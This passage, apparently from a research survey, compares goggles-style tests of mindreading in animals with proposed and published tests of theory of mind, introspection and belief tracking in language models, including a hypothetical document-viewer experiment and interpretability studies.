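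This kind of rule is more complicated than the one the test was designed to exclude. Heyes had earlier discussed a simpler cue, an imaginary straight line from eye to object with nothing in between. That cue can't distinguish the two screens, because both interrupt the line. Success would therefore rule out the simpler cue but not the rule that allows for transparent barriers.

Heyes accepts that Lurz's proposal is coherent, but she doesn't think it is a reason to reject the test. Nobody has independent evidence that animals think about transparency in this way, or has outlined a practical experiment to provide it. Until someone does, she considers the proposal another example of underdetermination. She suggests that experiments using screens with different properties might distinguish the two explanations. She regards success in a goggles test as progress rather than proof of full mindreading.

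Heyes probably expects too much of the objection. Apes and ravens deal with barriers every day, so it wouldn't be surprising if they noticed which ones they could see through. A rule that rivals go for food they have a clear line to would also be useful to them. It is harder for Lurz to explain how the animal applies the label "not opaque" to a barrier that looks opaque at the time.

Karg's fly screen presents this difficulty. When the chimpanzee chose a box, the screen lid looked opaque from its own side. To avoid that box by using line of sight, it had to treat the same lid as opaque from one position and see-through from another. Karg and colleagues point out that this may require imagining how the lid looks to the experimenter, an ability that in children tends to accompany an understanding of false beliefs. Kano's cloth barrier, which was see-through only from close up, raises the same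 issue. Meltzoff and Brooks reply more generally that the subject must at least learn how a barrier affects its own view and apply this to others.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews raised a different objection in 2005. An animal wearing opaque goggles finds that it can't do much, and it may expect anyone else in those goggles to be equally helpless. This explanation would account for a preference for begging from the person in the see-through pair, but it fits the other experiments less well. The ravens, for example, had learned that peepholes are useful for finding food, but they would still have needed to expect peepholes to be useful to a bird they could only hear.

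In *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (2017), Lurz and colleagues used mirrors to separate seeing from having a direct line of gaze. A person could see the chimpanzee in a mirror but not directly. The researchers measured how often the chimpanzee made gestures that work only if someone sees them. Kano and colleagues cite the study as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation, since a chimpanzee following a rule about straight lines would have no reason to gesture to someone who could see it only by reflection.

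Mirrors add another cue, however, which is the reflection of the person's eyes. Light follows the same path in both directions, so if the person can see the chimpanzee's eyes in the mirror, the chimpanzee can also see the person's. A rule to gesture whenever eyes are visible would therefore work as well with a reflection as with a face. This makes the mirror test better at ruling out a rule based on a straight line of sight than at ruling out behaviour rules in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the most committed sceptics still find logical problems in such designs.

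An animal that attributes seeing may still not attribute beliefs. Heyes hoped that the goggles test would help distinguish full mindreading from minimal theory of mind, but a minimal mindreader might also pass if it could learn from experience which barriers limit an agent's field. It would conclude that the man behind the opaque cloth did not encounter the object in its new place, and so still registers it in the old one. Kano and colleagues accept that their apes may have done this. They propose testing whether apes can anticipate what someone will do after mistaking one object for another, which an animal that tracks only registrations should be unable to do.

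## A goggles-style test for a language model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a goggles test of a language model. The closest experiments each use part of the method. In the game of asking, telling and passing, the model acts on what a teammate knows. Ackerman knew of no earlier test that made a model choose actions as a player in this way. But the rules specify who can see what, so the model doesn't have to learn this from its own experience. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, asked a model what help a copy of itself would need. The model could answer by reasoning from its own case, but the experiment had no equivalent of the goggles.

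A full version would be easy to run, but a success would be harder to interpret, because everything a model experiences in a conversation reaches it as text or other data that the tester can copy.

### What the design requires

| Requirement | With ravens | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is new and arbitrary | A red or blue border | An invented name for a piece of software |
| The subject learns from its own experience what the cue means | It tries to look through each screen | It opens documents in each program and finds text missing from some |
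| The subject never sees anyone else use the thing | No other bird goes near the screens | The conversation includes no reports from other users |
| The test scene is the same for every group | Border colours swap between birds | Program names swap between runs |
| The test itself teaches nothing | Rewards favour neither colour | Each run is a new conversation without feedback |

Training text contains many examples of people who missed something because an attachment failed to load or a message arrived cut short, so only the invented name for the problem is new to the model. The original design is similar, since ravens know about barriers before they encounter a red-bordered screen. In both cases, the subject has to learn which cue goes with which property.

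First-hand experience is much harder to define for a model. When a model uses a tool, it writes a call, such as a request to open a file, and software carries out the call and adds the result to the prompt. *EviCraft* (2026), a study of models that play the computer game Minecraft, treats the model and its tools as one system, so anything either one reads counts as the system's information. Some standard Minecraft tools find blocks by searching the game's data without checking whether anything hides them, so a model can head for a block that it could not have seen. A goggles test has to block similar shortcuts. If a document viewer reports "lines 1–20 of 30", or its manual mentions a length limit, the model has been told that the viewer cuts documents short and doesn't have to work that out from experience.

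As a working definition, a model's experience of a viewer is first-hand if the model makes the calls itself, no text states the viewer's fault, and the model can find the fault only by comparing the results of different calls.

Even this is less than a raven has, because a raven that has looked through a screen has a memory that nobody else can read. Mukherjee and Chang point out that a current model's replies depend only on its input. If a tester pastes in an exact record of calls that another copy made, the model will therefore be in the same state as if it had made them itself.

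Models can sometimes detect that someone else wrote part of their output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier processing, it accepted the word as intentional. But "bread" stood out because it didn't fit what the model was about to write, and a record of sensible calls from another copy would contain no such clue.

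The model must also notice the fault, and it may fail to do so. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes an experiment in which 14 models used three tools whose results had been corrupted. On average, the models adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time with every tool, and 68 per cent of the time with web search. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that silent faults are the hardest for models to detect. A viewer that drops text without an error message has a silent fault.

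Asking the model which viewer drops text would show whether it had learned this, but would also prompt it to state the rule just before the test. The tester can avoid this by copying the conversation at the end of the learning phase, then questioning one copy and testing the other, which is impossible in experiments with ravens.

### Two viewers and a notice

The following design is hypothetical, and so are its results. The model works as an office assistant, and each run has three steps:

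1. The model gets two document viewers, Torvo and Melku, and a slower program that shows the original file. It opens twelve documents in all three and answers questions about them. One viewer silently leaves out the last third of every document, while the other shows everything.
2. A new notice arrives. Its last third says that Ruth's budget meeting has moved from Room 4 to Room 9. The model reads the original file. The office records show that Ruth opened the notice in Torvo and read everything on her screen.
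3. As in the earlier test with the finance director and the temp, the model can send Ruth one reminder, either the new room or the advice to bring printed copies, which the notice doesn't mention. It should choose the room only if she missed the change.

In the dropping group, Ruth uses the viewer that left out text when the model tried it. In the complete group, she uses the viewer that showed everything. In each group, her viewer is Torvo in half the runs and Melku in the other half. The tester also varies which viewer the model tries first.

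The test text is therefore identical for both groups. Both have also used one faulty viewer and one working one, so they have encountered the same amount of missing text. A difference between the groups can't come from a preference for one name or a general tendency to warn people after finding a fault.

Suppose the tester does 200 runs per group, and the model tells Ruth about the room in 78 per cent of runs in the dropping group and 31 per cent in the complete group:

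**difference = 78 − 31 = 47 percentage points**

**standard error = √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points**

**95% interval = 47 ± 1.96 × 4.4 ≈ 47 ± 9 points**

The interval runs from about 38 to 56 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This assumes the runs are independent. If the tester used only 20 notices, with ten runs each per group, and runs with the same notice tended to turn out alike (a correlation of 0.2), the interval would widen to about 14 points either way. Writing 200 different notices would be better.

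The 31 per cent in the complete group is unsurprising, because models often explain more than necessary. Mukherjee and Chang told GPT-4-Turbo that another instance was about to take a standard test of understanding characters' motives, and asked it to write extra instructions only if they would help. It wrote at least 1,506 characters in all 250 trials, although the test-takers scored almost perfectly without help. When told that the test-taker was a copy of itself, it wrote slightly longer instructions on average.

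Giving advice carried no penalty in that experiment, whereas the limit of one reminder gives the model a reason to hold back. Comparing the two groups controls for any remaining tendency to over-inform.

The 78 per cent may also include runs in which the model didn't notice the fault. Suppose questioning the copies shows that it noticed in only 80 per cent of runs. If the model tells Ruth about the room 31 per cent of the time when it hasn't noticed, it must tell her about 90 per cent of the time when it has, to average 78 per cent. A small difference between the groups could therefore mean that the model never learned about the viewers, rather than that it failed to apply what it learned to Ruth.

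### What the comparison groups would show

A difference of 47 points would show that the model applied something it had learned about a viewer to a decision about Ruth. The tester could narrow down what it applied by adding further groups, again comparing runs with a dropping viewer to runs with a complete one in each group.

| Change to the design | If the difference stays near 47 points | If the difference falls to near zero |
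|---|---|---|
| The model reads a description of the viewers instead of trying them | Trying them added nothing to the information | Trying them mattered, or the model overlooked the description |
| A backup folder that saved the notice through the viewer replaces Ruth | Tracking which text got through may be enough | Something about Ruth mattered, though perhaps only the wording |
| The room change is in the part that both viewers show | The model warns anyone who used the faulty viewer | The model works out which lines Ruth missed |

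The description could be one sentence saying that Torvo leaves out the last third of every document and Melku shows everything. If the difference disappeared, the tester would need to know whether the model had understood this sentence. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices by 20 models, uses the term "description-history gap" for differences between choosing from stated odds and choosing from a record of outcomes. Such a gap could appear here for reasons unrelated to mindreading. The tester should therefore also let the model choose a viewer for its own reading. If it avoids Torvo after reading the description, it has understood the sentence but not applied it to Ruth.

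In the backup folder test, the model could add one line to the saved copy, either the new room or the reminder about printed copies. A model that tracks knowledge should add the room to the copy as readily as it tells Ruth about it, since Ruth and the copy lack the same line. A further event can separate the two cases, as it did with the photograph. If a colleague reads the whole notice to Ruth over the phone, the model should stop telling her about the room but still add it to the saved copy.

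Moving the room change to the first third of the notice tests whether the model is only treating one viewer as bad. Andrews's objection about helpless animals in opaque goggles has a close parallel here, because a model could predict that anyone who uses a faulty viewer will need help. Ruth would have read the new room number in either viewer, so the model should now recommend printed copies in both groups.

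These comparisons need larger samples than the main result. With 200 runs in each cell, the interval for the gap between two such differences is about 12 points either way, so a drop from 47 points to 40 could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take roughly 1,200 runs per cell, which is practical with a model.

The last comparison adapts Heyes's groups with agreeing and conflicting rewards. The model plays many rounds in one conversation, each with a new notice, and is told after each round whether its reminder earned a point. In the agreeing group, mentioning the room earns the point when Ruth's viewer dropped the text. In the conflicting group, it earns the point when her viewer showed everything. In both groups, the other reminder earns the point in the remaining rounds.

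Suppose the model needs 6 rounds on average to become reliable when the scoring matches who had access to the information, and 15 when the scoring is reversed. As with the ravens, the extra rounds would show that the model started with an expectation about who needed the information. If it learned equally fast in both groups, it may have treated the names as arbitrary signals, but a capable model might also have had the expectation and worked out within a round or two that the scoring was reversed. Its choices before the first feedback are therefore the best evidence of what it expected.

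### The line-of-sight objection becomes stronger

Heyes answered Lurz's line-of-sight objection by pointing to the lack of independent evidence that animals reason in that way. That reply doesn't help with a language model, which can write the whole argument down:

1. Torvo left out the last third of every document.
2. Ruth read the notice in Torvo.
3. The room change is in the last third, so it was not on her screen.
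4. People who haven't had the new room number on their screen go to the old room.

The first three steps describe software and text. The fourth is a behaviour rule, common enough in ordinary writing that any capable model would have learned it. The model could tell Ruth about the room without representing its own experience or hers. The same steps would apply to a colleague the model had never heard of, and the first three would also apply to the backup folder.

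A raven has to look through the screen to get its information, whereas the model's information is in the transcript, which anyone can read. The tester could therefore give the transcript to a different model, labelled as another assistant's work, and present the same scene with Ruth. If the second model told her about the room as often as the first did, we would have no reason to think that making the calls contributed anything beyond what the transcript records.

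An open-weight model, which researchers can download and alter, would let testers copy the animals' situation more closely. Such a model draws on earlier text as it produces each new word, and a tester can block it from drawing on a chosen passage while leaving that passage in the transcript. Torvo could then return complete documents, with the last third of each blocked for this model alone. A second model reading the transcript would find nothing wrong with Torvo, unless the first had written about the missing text or revealed the gap in its answers. If the first model still treated Ruth as someone who had missed the end of the notice, the transcript alone could not explain the result.

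This would make the experience private but would not answer Lurz's objection, because the model could still classify Torvo as a viewer that drops text and then follow the same four steps without writing them out.

### Do models have private knowledge of themselves?

On the strongest interpretation of a goggles test, the subject remembers what it could see through the screen and assumes that someone else would see the same. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) connects this projection from self to other with simulation theory, which Robert Gordon proposed in 1986. According to this theory, people predict others by using their own thinking and decision-making as a model, rather than by applying a separate theory of how minds work.

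Projection could explain something that a transcript can't only if the model knew things about its own states that outsiders don't. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example, since you can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour.

The most direct evidence for something like this in a model comes from Lindsey. To get an internal pattern for capital letters, Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then tested the model's access to its own state by adding the pattern to its processing and asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named concepts injected this way about 20 per cent of the time under the best settings. They reported the injection before writing anything from which they could have inferred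 it. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that a model must monitor its own states to notice an injection, because it might only detect that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without interfering with its processing. Four open-weight models often reported injections in these trials too, even after instructions to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models this way, so those models might do better.

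They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only a basic encoding of the input words did as well as the models, so success did not require privileged access to that activity.

A similar comparison concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and judged whether its own temperature was high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the actual setting, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did.

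### Knowledge of what one would do

Projection might rely on something simpler than access to internal states. To predict what Ruth will do after reading a shortened notice, a model could work out what it would do after reading the same notice. It would still have to predict its own behaviour accurately.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this across nine evaluations. They used nine models from six companies and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers asked models to predict rates like these and correlated the predictions with the measured behaviour. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

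| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
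| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Each model's answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of AI assistants rather than a model of themselves. The one difference was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

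In another comparison relevant to the goggles design, models were shown a record of their own past behaviour, and their predictions correlated with their later results at 0.19. An outside model shown the same record reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and having produced the behaviour gave the model no advantage in using it. However, this evidence concerns broad tendencies, and a model might know more about what happened in a single conversation.

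Training can give models some ability to predict themselves. In an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model trained on the same evidence. Singh and colleagues point out that the model may have done this by simulating its own processing, which needs no separate representation of its states and would be close to what simulation theory describes. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no advantage for self-prediction in two small models that learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect answers. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did.

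The best recent evidence for privileged self-knowledge comes from models' explanations of their own decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models made decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation delivered. They also tried replacing the explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same initial answer. A model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family.

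The advantage was consistent, but it may not come from privileged access. Two models can diagnose the same patient for different reasons. If each writes down the reasons it would normally weigh, its explanation will fit its own later decisions better, even if it can't observe how it reached the diagnosis. Researchers could test this by having a fresh copy of the same model explain the answer without having produced it. If the copy's explanations helped as much as the original's, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that, in an earlier study of models' judgements about language, similarity between models largely explained the advantage of self-reports.

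### Would projection leave other signs?

A subject that predicts what others will do by imagining itself in their place should sometimes forget to correct for what it alone knows. Language models make errors that look like this in role-play, when their characters repeat speech they couldn't hear. But Zhang found that this hidden speech leaked into the dialogue nearly as much when models wrote the lines as the scene's author instead of playing the character, so taking the character's place was not the main cause. The models may have used the hidden speech simply because it was in the prompt. Giving them only what the character could observe stopped the leak.

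*The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) found no such error in GPT-5 in the experiment mentioned earlier, which varied what the reader knew about an object's location. One of the usual signs of projection is therefore missing, but projection is still possible, because a model that projected and then corrected perfectly would give the same result.

Results from Ackerman's game also fit poorly with projection. Recent models without reasoning traces judged a teammate's knowledge much better than their own, and across models without traces, self-knowledge scores were unrelated to scores on the other tasks. If models understood others by starting from themselves, we would expect the two abilities to be correlated.

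Projection therefore has little support as an explanation of how models work out what others know. A weaker form remains plausible, in which a model uses the same processing to interpret a notice and to predict how Ruth will interpret it. An ambiguous notice could test this, such as one saying that Wednesday's meeting has "moved forward two days", which some readers take to mean Monday and others Friday. The tester would find models that read the notice differently, then ask each one in a new conversation when Ruth will turn up. Their answers should differ if they rely on their own readings, but tend to agree if they rely on the same general knowledge about people.

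## Looking for one knowledge state behind many answers

No matter how a model works out what Ruth knows, it should be able to use the result for more than one purpose. If it concludes that she missed the news about Room 9, it should expect her at Room 4, tell her about the change and not send a colleague to her for directions. Andrew Whiten proposed this kind of connection as the mark of mindreading in animals in 1994 and returned to the idea in *Humans are not alone in computing how others see the world* (2013). On his account, a mindreader links many cues to many actions through one intermediate state, which psychologists call an intervening variable.

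Thirst is the standard example. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a salt injection each make a rat press a lever for water more often, drink more and tolerate more bitter quinine in its water. A psychologist could list nine separate links between cause and effect, or suppose that three causes make the rat thirsty and that thirst has three effects. Similarly, Whiten's mindreading chimpanzee treats several scenes as signs that a rival, B, has one piece of knowledge, "B knows the food is at X". It then uses that one conclusion to decide whether to race for the food, whether to pretend that X is empty and whether to tell a friend.

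Suppose Ruth can learn in any of four ways that her keys have moved: by watching, by phone, from a note or from a security recording. An assistant has to predict where she will look, and decide whether to tell her and whether to send someone to her for the keys. Linking each cue directly to each action takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. Linking each cue to "Ruth knows where the keys are", and that state to each action, takes 4 + 3 = 7. A fifth cue would add three direct links, but only one if the cues go through the knowledge state. With two cues and two actions, both arrangements need four links, so an experiment that small can't show that using a knowledge state takes fewer.

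The saving alone is not evidence that a subject uses the variable. A subject that does use it should apply a new cue learned while performing one action to the other two without further learning. The effects on different actions should also be proportional. If a phone call shifts predictions of where Ruth will look by 80 points and decisions to tell her by 60, a vague remark that shifts the predictions by 40 points should shift the decisions by about 30, as long as no score is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

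Bugnyar and colleagues call Whiten's proposal the closest thing to a criterion both sides of the animal debate could accept. Heyes has two reservations. The variable in Whiten's diagram looks like full mindreading, which may be too much to expect of an evolutionary precursor. Success with a new cue also doesn't establish that the variable exists, because separate links can spread to new cues by generalisation or mediated conditioning, as might have happened with Arthur.

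Generalisation is an even greater problem with language models. "Her colleague phoned her" and "her colleague texted her" are used in almost the same way in ordinary writing, so a model that had learned three separate links from phone calls would probably extend all three to text messages. Passing with a new cue is informative only if its wording has little in common with that of the old cues.

### Do the answers fit together?

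If a model's answers come from one general understanding of minds, they should agree across tasks that differ only on the surface. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, built two such tasks. In one, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. His beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The researchers tried all 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents. Jason should walk to the basket in only 36 of them, when he thinks it holds a fruit he likes and the box doesn't.

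The other task replaces the fruit with film genres and the distance with time. Jason is at a festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Every version of the fruit task has an exact counterpart in the film task.

GPT-4o did fairly well on each task separately. Its predictions agreed better with a set of rules that combined Jason's beliefs, desires and costs than with simpler rules such as "always the box". But its predictions in one task were a poor guide to its predictions in the other. The researchers also reversed the question, giving GPT-4o an action and asking what Jason must believe or want.

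| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two tasks |
|---|---|
| Jason's action | 0.48 |
| His beliefs | 0.78 |
| His desires | 0.18 |
| His beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Finally, the researchers tested whether GPT-4o would predict an action from the beliefs or desires it had inferred from that same action. It did not do so reliably. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill does not come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

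The results are less negative than the title suggests on the narrower question of whether a model tracks what people know. Inferences about belief carried over fairly well, and those about desire were the weakest. A sensible predictor could also give somewhat different answers in the two tasks, because someone who would walk 50 steps for an orange might not wait another 85 minutes for a romance.

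A model could also accurately track what Ruth knows within one story and still lack principles that carry over from fruit to films. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) separates these two abilities by comparing a theory of mind to a programming language, with words such as "knows" and "wants", and an understanding of one situation to a program written in that language. In this analogy, Muchovej and colleagues tested for the language, whereas Whiten's variable, "B knows the food is at X", is part of a single program.

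GPT-4o is also an old model, and the researchers tested its May 2024 version in November 2024. They expected other language models to perform similarly, but allowed that larger future ones might develop a theory of mind. Later evidence on coherence is indirect. GPT-5 in *SimpleToM* and Claude Opus 4.6 in Ackerman's game correctly judged what others knew, but often failed to use that information. GPT-5.2 nearly always acted correctly in Ackerman's game.

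A more direct test is to ask the model several questions about Ruth after the same story, each in its own copy of the conversation. Suppose the model gets each of three questions right in 80 per cent of stories. If the errors are independent, it will get all three right in about 51 per cent. If all three answers depend on one state that is wrong in 20 per cent of stories, it will get all three right in 80 per cent. Difficult stories would also make errors occur together, so the tester needs a comparison question about the photograph on the office wall. If the three answers about Ruth are wrong together in stories where the model is right about the photograph, general confusion about the story is a less likely cause.

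### Fitting rival accounts to choices

Researchers can also look for a hidden state in a long series of choices. They turn several accounts of how a player might decide into formulas for the probability of the next move, then test which formula best predicts the player's actual moves. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*.

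In their inspection game, the player is an employee who works or shirks, and a computer plays an employer who inspects or doesn't. They make 150 choices, each without knowing the other's current move. The researchers compared three accounts of learning:

- **Reward learning:** the player repeats whatever has paid well and represents nothing about the employer.
- **Fictitious play:** the player estimates how often the employer inspects and chooses the best reply.
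- **Influence play:** the player also expects its own choices to affect the employer, for example that shirking now will bring an inspection later.

They included a player that mixes its choices at fixed rates without learning. They also prompted a model to predict the employer's next move and used the best reply to that prediction as the model's own move. After finding the best account for each group, they simulated players that followed it and compared the simulated choices with the real ones.

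| Player | Best account | Worked (real / simulated) | Changed choice (real / simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% / 35% | 46% / 48% |
| DeepSeek | reward learning | 1% / 66% | 0.4% / 7% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | fictitious play | 40% / 34% | 39% / 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | reward learning | 5% / 59% | 4% / 9% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | influence play | 47% / 44% | 70% / 69% |
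| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | influence play | 23% / 26% | 22% / 29% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% / 32% | 53% / 43% |

Without the prediction prompt, no learning account described Gemini better than the fixed mix did.

The simulations show that the best-fitting of several accounts may still be a poor one. Reward learning fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 better than the other accounts did, but a simulated reward learner worked most of the time, while the real models almost always shirked. The two models had settled on one answer rather than learning from rewards in any useful sense.

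The prediction prompt makes the apparent shift to mindreading hard to interpret. A player that must predict its opponent and then gets the best reply to its prediction will tend to look as if it tracks its opponent, because the procedure builds in that structure. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did significantly worse, yet influence play still best described Gemini's choices.

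GPT-5 provides better evidence because nobody told it to predict anything. In a second game, rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, it played computer opponents of three levels of sophistication. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse but GPT-5 did better, and it outscored people at every level. The account that best described its play was that a player reasons about what the opponent expects.

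A programmed opponent chooses its moves by applying a rule to earlier moves, and a good pattern-finder might discover that rule without representing anyone's expectations. Sohail and colleagues did not include a general pattern-finder among the rival explanations of GPT-5's play, so their results count against reward learning but are weaker evidence against subtler behaviour rules. These games also require a model to infer what an opponent will do or how deeply it reasons, which is not quite the same as inferring what the opponent has seen or heard.

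### Reading a model's internal state

With an open-weight model, researchers can look for the variable directly. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word. Researchers run the model on many stories, record these numbers, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to use them to separate stories in which Ruth thinks the keys are in the drawer from stories in which she thinks they are in the coat. If the probe succeeds on new stories, the numbers contain information that correlates with her belief.

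*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early success from 2024, when Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained probes on attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could read the character's belief separately from what the reader knew to be true, and they also worked on tasks other than the one used to train them. Information can be present in many tasks without the model using it, so this transfer doesn't show that the representations affect behaviour, though *Agentic Large Language Models* takes it as a sign that they do. The researchers found stronger evidence when they altered these representations and the models' scores changed.

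Steele and colleagues give an example of the difference between information being present in a model and the model using it. In their texts, Anna believes that a cup is blue when it is really red. A probe on one model identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour word belonged to the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. But *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that the part of the model's state at that word which controlled its answers barely distinguished between the two.

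### Changing what the model has stored

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Researchers run the model on two texts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other and see how the answer changes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using sets of 80 short stories that it answered correctly. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model is told to answer "unknown" if a character couldn't know.

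The researchers concluded that the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
3. When it reads the question, it looks for the drink whose stored marks match Carla and the cup, and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second".
4. It uses this mark to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

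They call this kind of step a lookback. To test the account, they used a second story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that Carla came first and had tea. They copied the model's state at the end of this prompt into the same place in the original run. A separate test used sentences saying who could observe whom.

| What the researchers copied | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
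| State at the end of the prompt, in layers 34 to 52 | coffee | beer |
| State at the end of the prompt, after layer 56 | coffee | tea |
| State at the sentences about who can observe whom, in layers 10 to 23, from a story where the character can observe | unknown | the drink the other character poured |

"Beer" is the most revealing answer because it was wrong in the original story and did not appear in the other one, so the researchers can't have copied the word itself. They must have copied something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. A model that only matched familiar phrases would not be expected to make this error. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models.

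Most of this mechanism isn't about belief. When neither character can observe the other, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" Only the copied observation sentences concern access to information, and they state explicitly who can observe whom. Prakash and colleagues also say that two-character stories can't establish exactly what the model retrieves when one character observes the other. It may be only a pointer to the other character's actions.

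### One store and two switches

Steele and colleagues examined the cue side of Whiten's diagram by asking whether a model stores a belief in the same place however it learns of it. Some of their texts state Anna's belief, while others leave the model to infer it from whom she saw painting the cup. For each kind of text, they found a small part of the internal state that controls the answer, then tested that part on the other kind. In the base models, each part recovered 74 to 97 per cent of its usual control when tested this way, so the models largely store stated and inferred beliefs in the same place.

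But the store isn't specific to belief. The same part controlled answers about the cup's real colour about 90 per cent as strongly, so it seems to hold the colour without recording that Anna believes it. The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question, where one small part of the state selects the believed colour and another selects the real one. The researchers took the belief-selecting part from a text about another object in another colour and copied it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then always gave the believed colour of the object in the question, not the colour from the other text. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief selector reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

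These models therefore appear to look up Anna's belief when a question requires it, rather than carry a finished record of it through the text. A chimpanzee has to remember what its rival saw because the scene is over, but a language model can still access the whole story. Whiten's proposal doesn't require the variable to exist before it is needed, so selecting its value at the question could still count, provided that every action uses the same selection.

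Some evidence against a single variable behind both reports and actions comes from a task that doesn't involve minds. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Changing the part of the model's internal state that controlled the reported colour changed that report every time but never changed who got the object. Changing another part changed who got the object every time, but changed the reported colour in only 32 per cent of cases. A model that works this way could correctly report what Ruth knows while acting on something else, which would fit the gaps in *SimpleToM* and Ackerman's game between stating what someone knows and using that knowledge.

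The two outputs might still share an earlier source. The researchers intervened in Qwen at layer 34 of 36, by which point the model may already have computed both answers. In Falcon3-3B, they intervened at layer 13 of 22, and changing the reported colour also changed who got the object in 49 per cent of cases. The difference may come from the depth of the intervention or from the models themselves.

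*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models, reports that the Pythia models have distinct "belief heads" for what it calls personal belief and attributed belief. Disabling the heads confirmed that the models used them, and the heads formed during training at about the same time as the corresponding abilities. The system found similar heads in OLMo. Disabling a component can show that a model needs it for a task, but the component may also serve other tasks, as the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed apparently did.

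None of these studies changed one knowledge state and then checked several kinds of action. A researcher could do this with the observation sentences by copying the state from a story in which Carla can observe Bob, then asking what she believes, which container she will pick up to get a beer, and whether Bob needs to tell her what he poured. If this one change alters all three answers as real observation would, the answers probably depend on a common state.

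Reasoning traces allow a version of this test without access to the model's internals. A model may write "Ruth doesn't know about Room 9" and then use that sentence in everything it does next. A tester could change the sentence to "Ruth knows about Room 9" and see which actions change. The sentence would then serve as the intervening variable, though the test can't show whether the model had such a variable before writing it. Gu and colleagues did something similar when they put a model's answer about awareness back into its prompt, and found that its predictions of behaviour improved.

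### Knowledge, or who was present?

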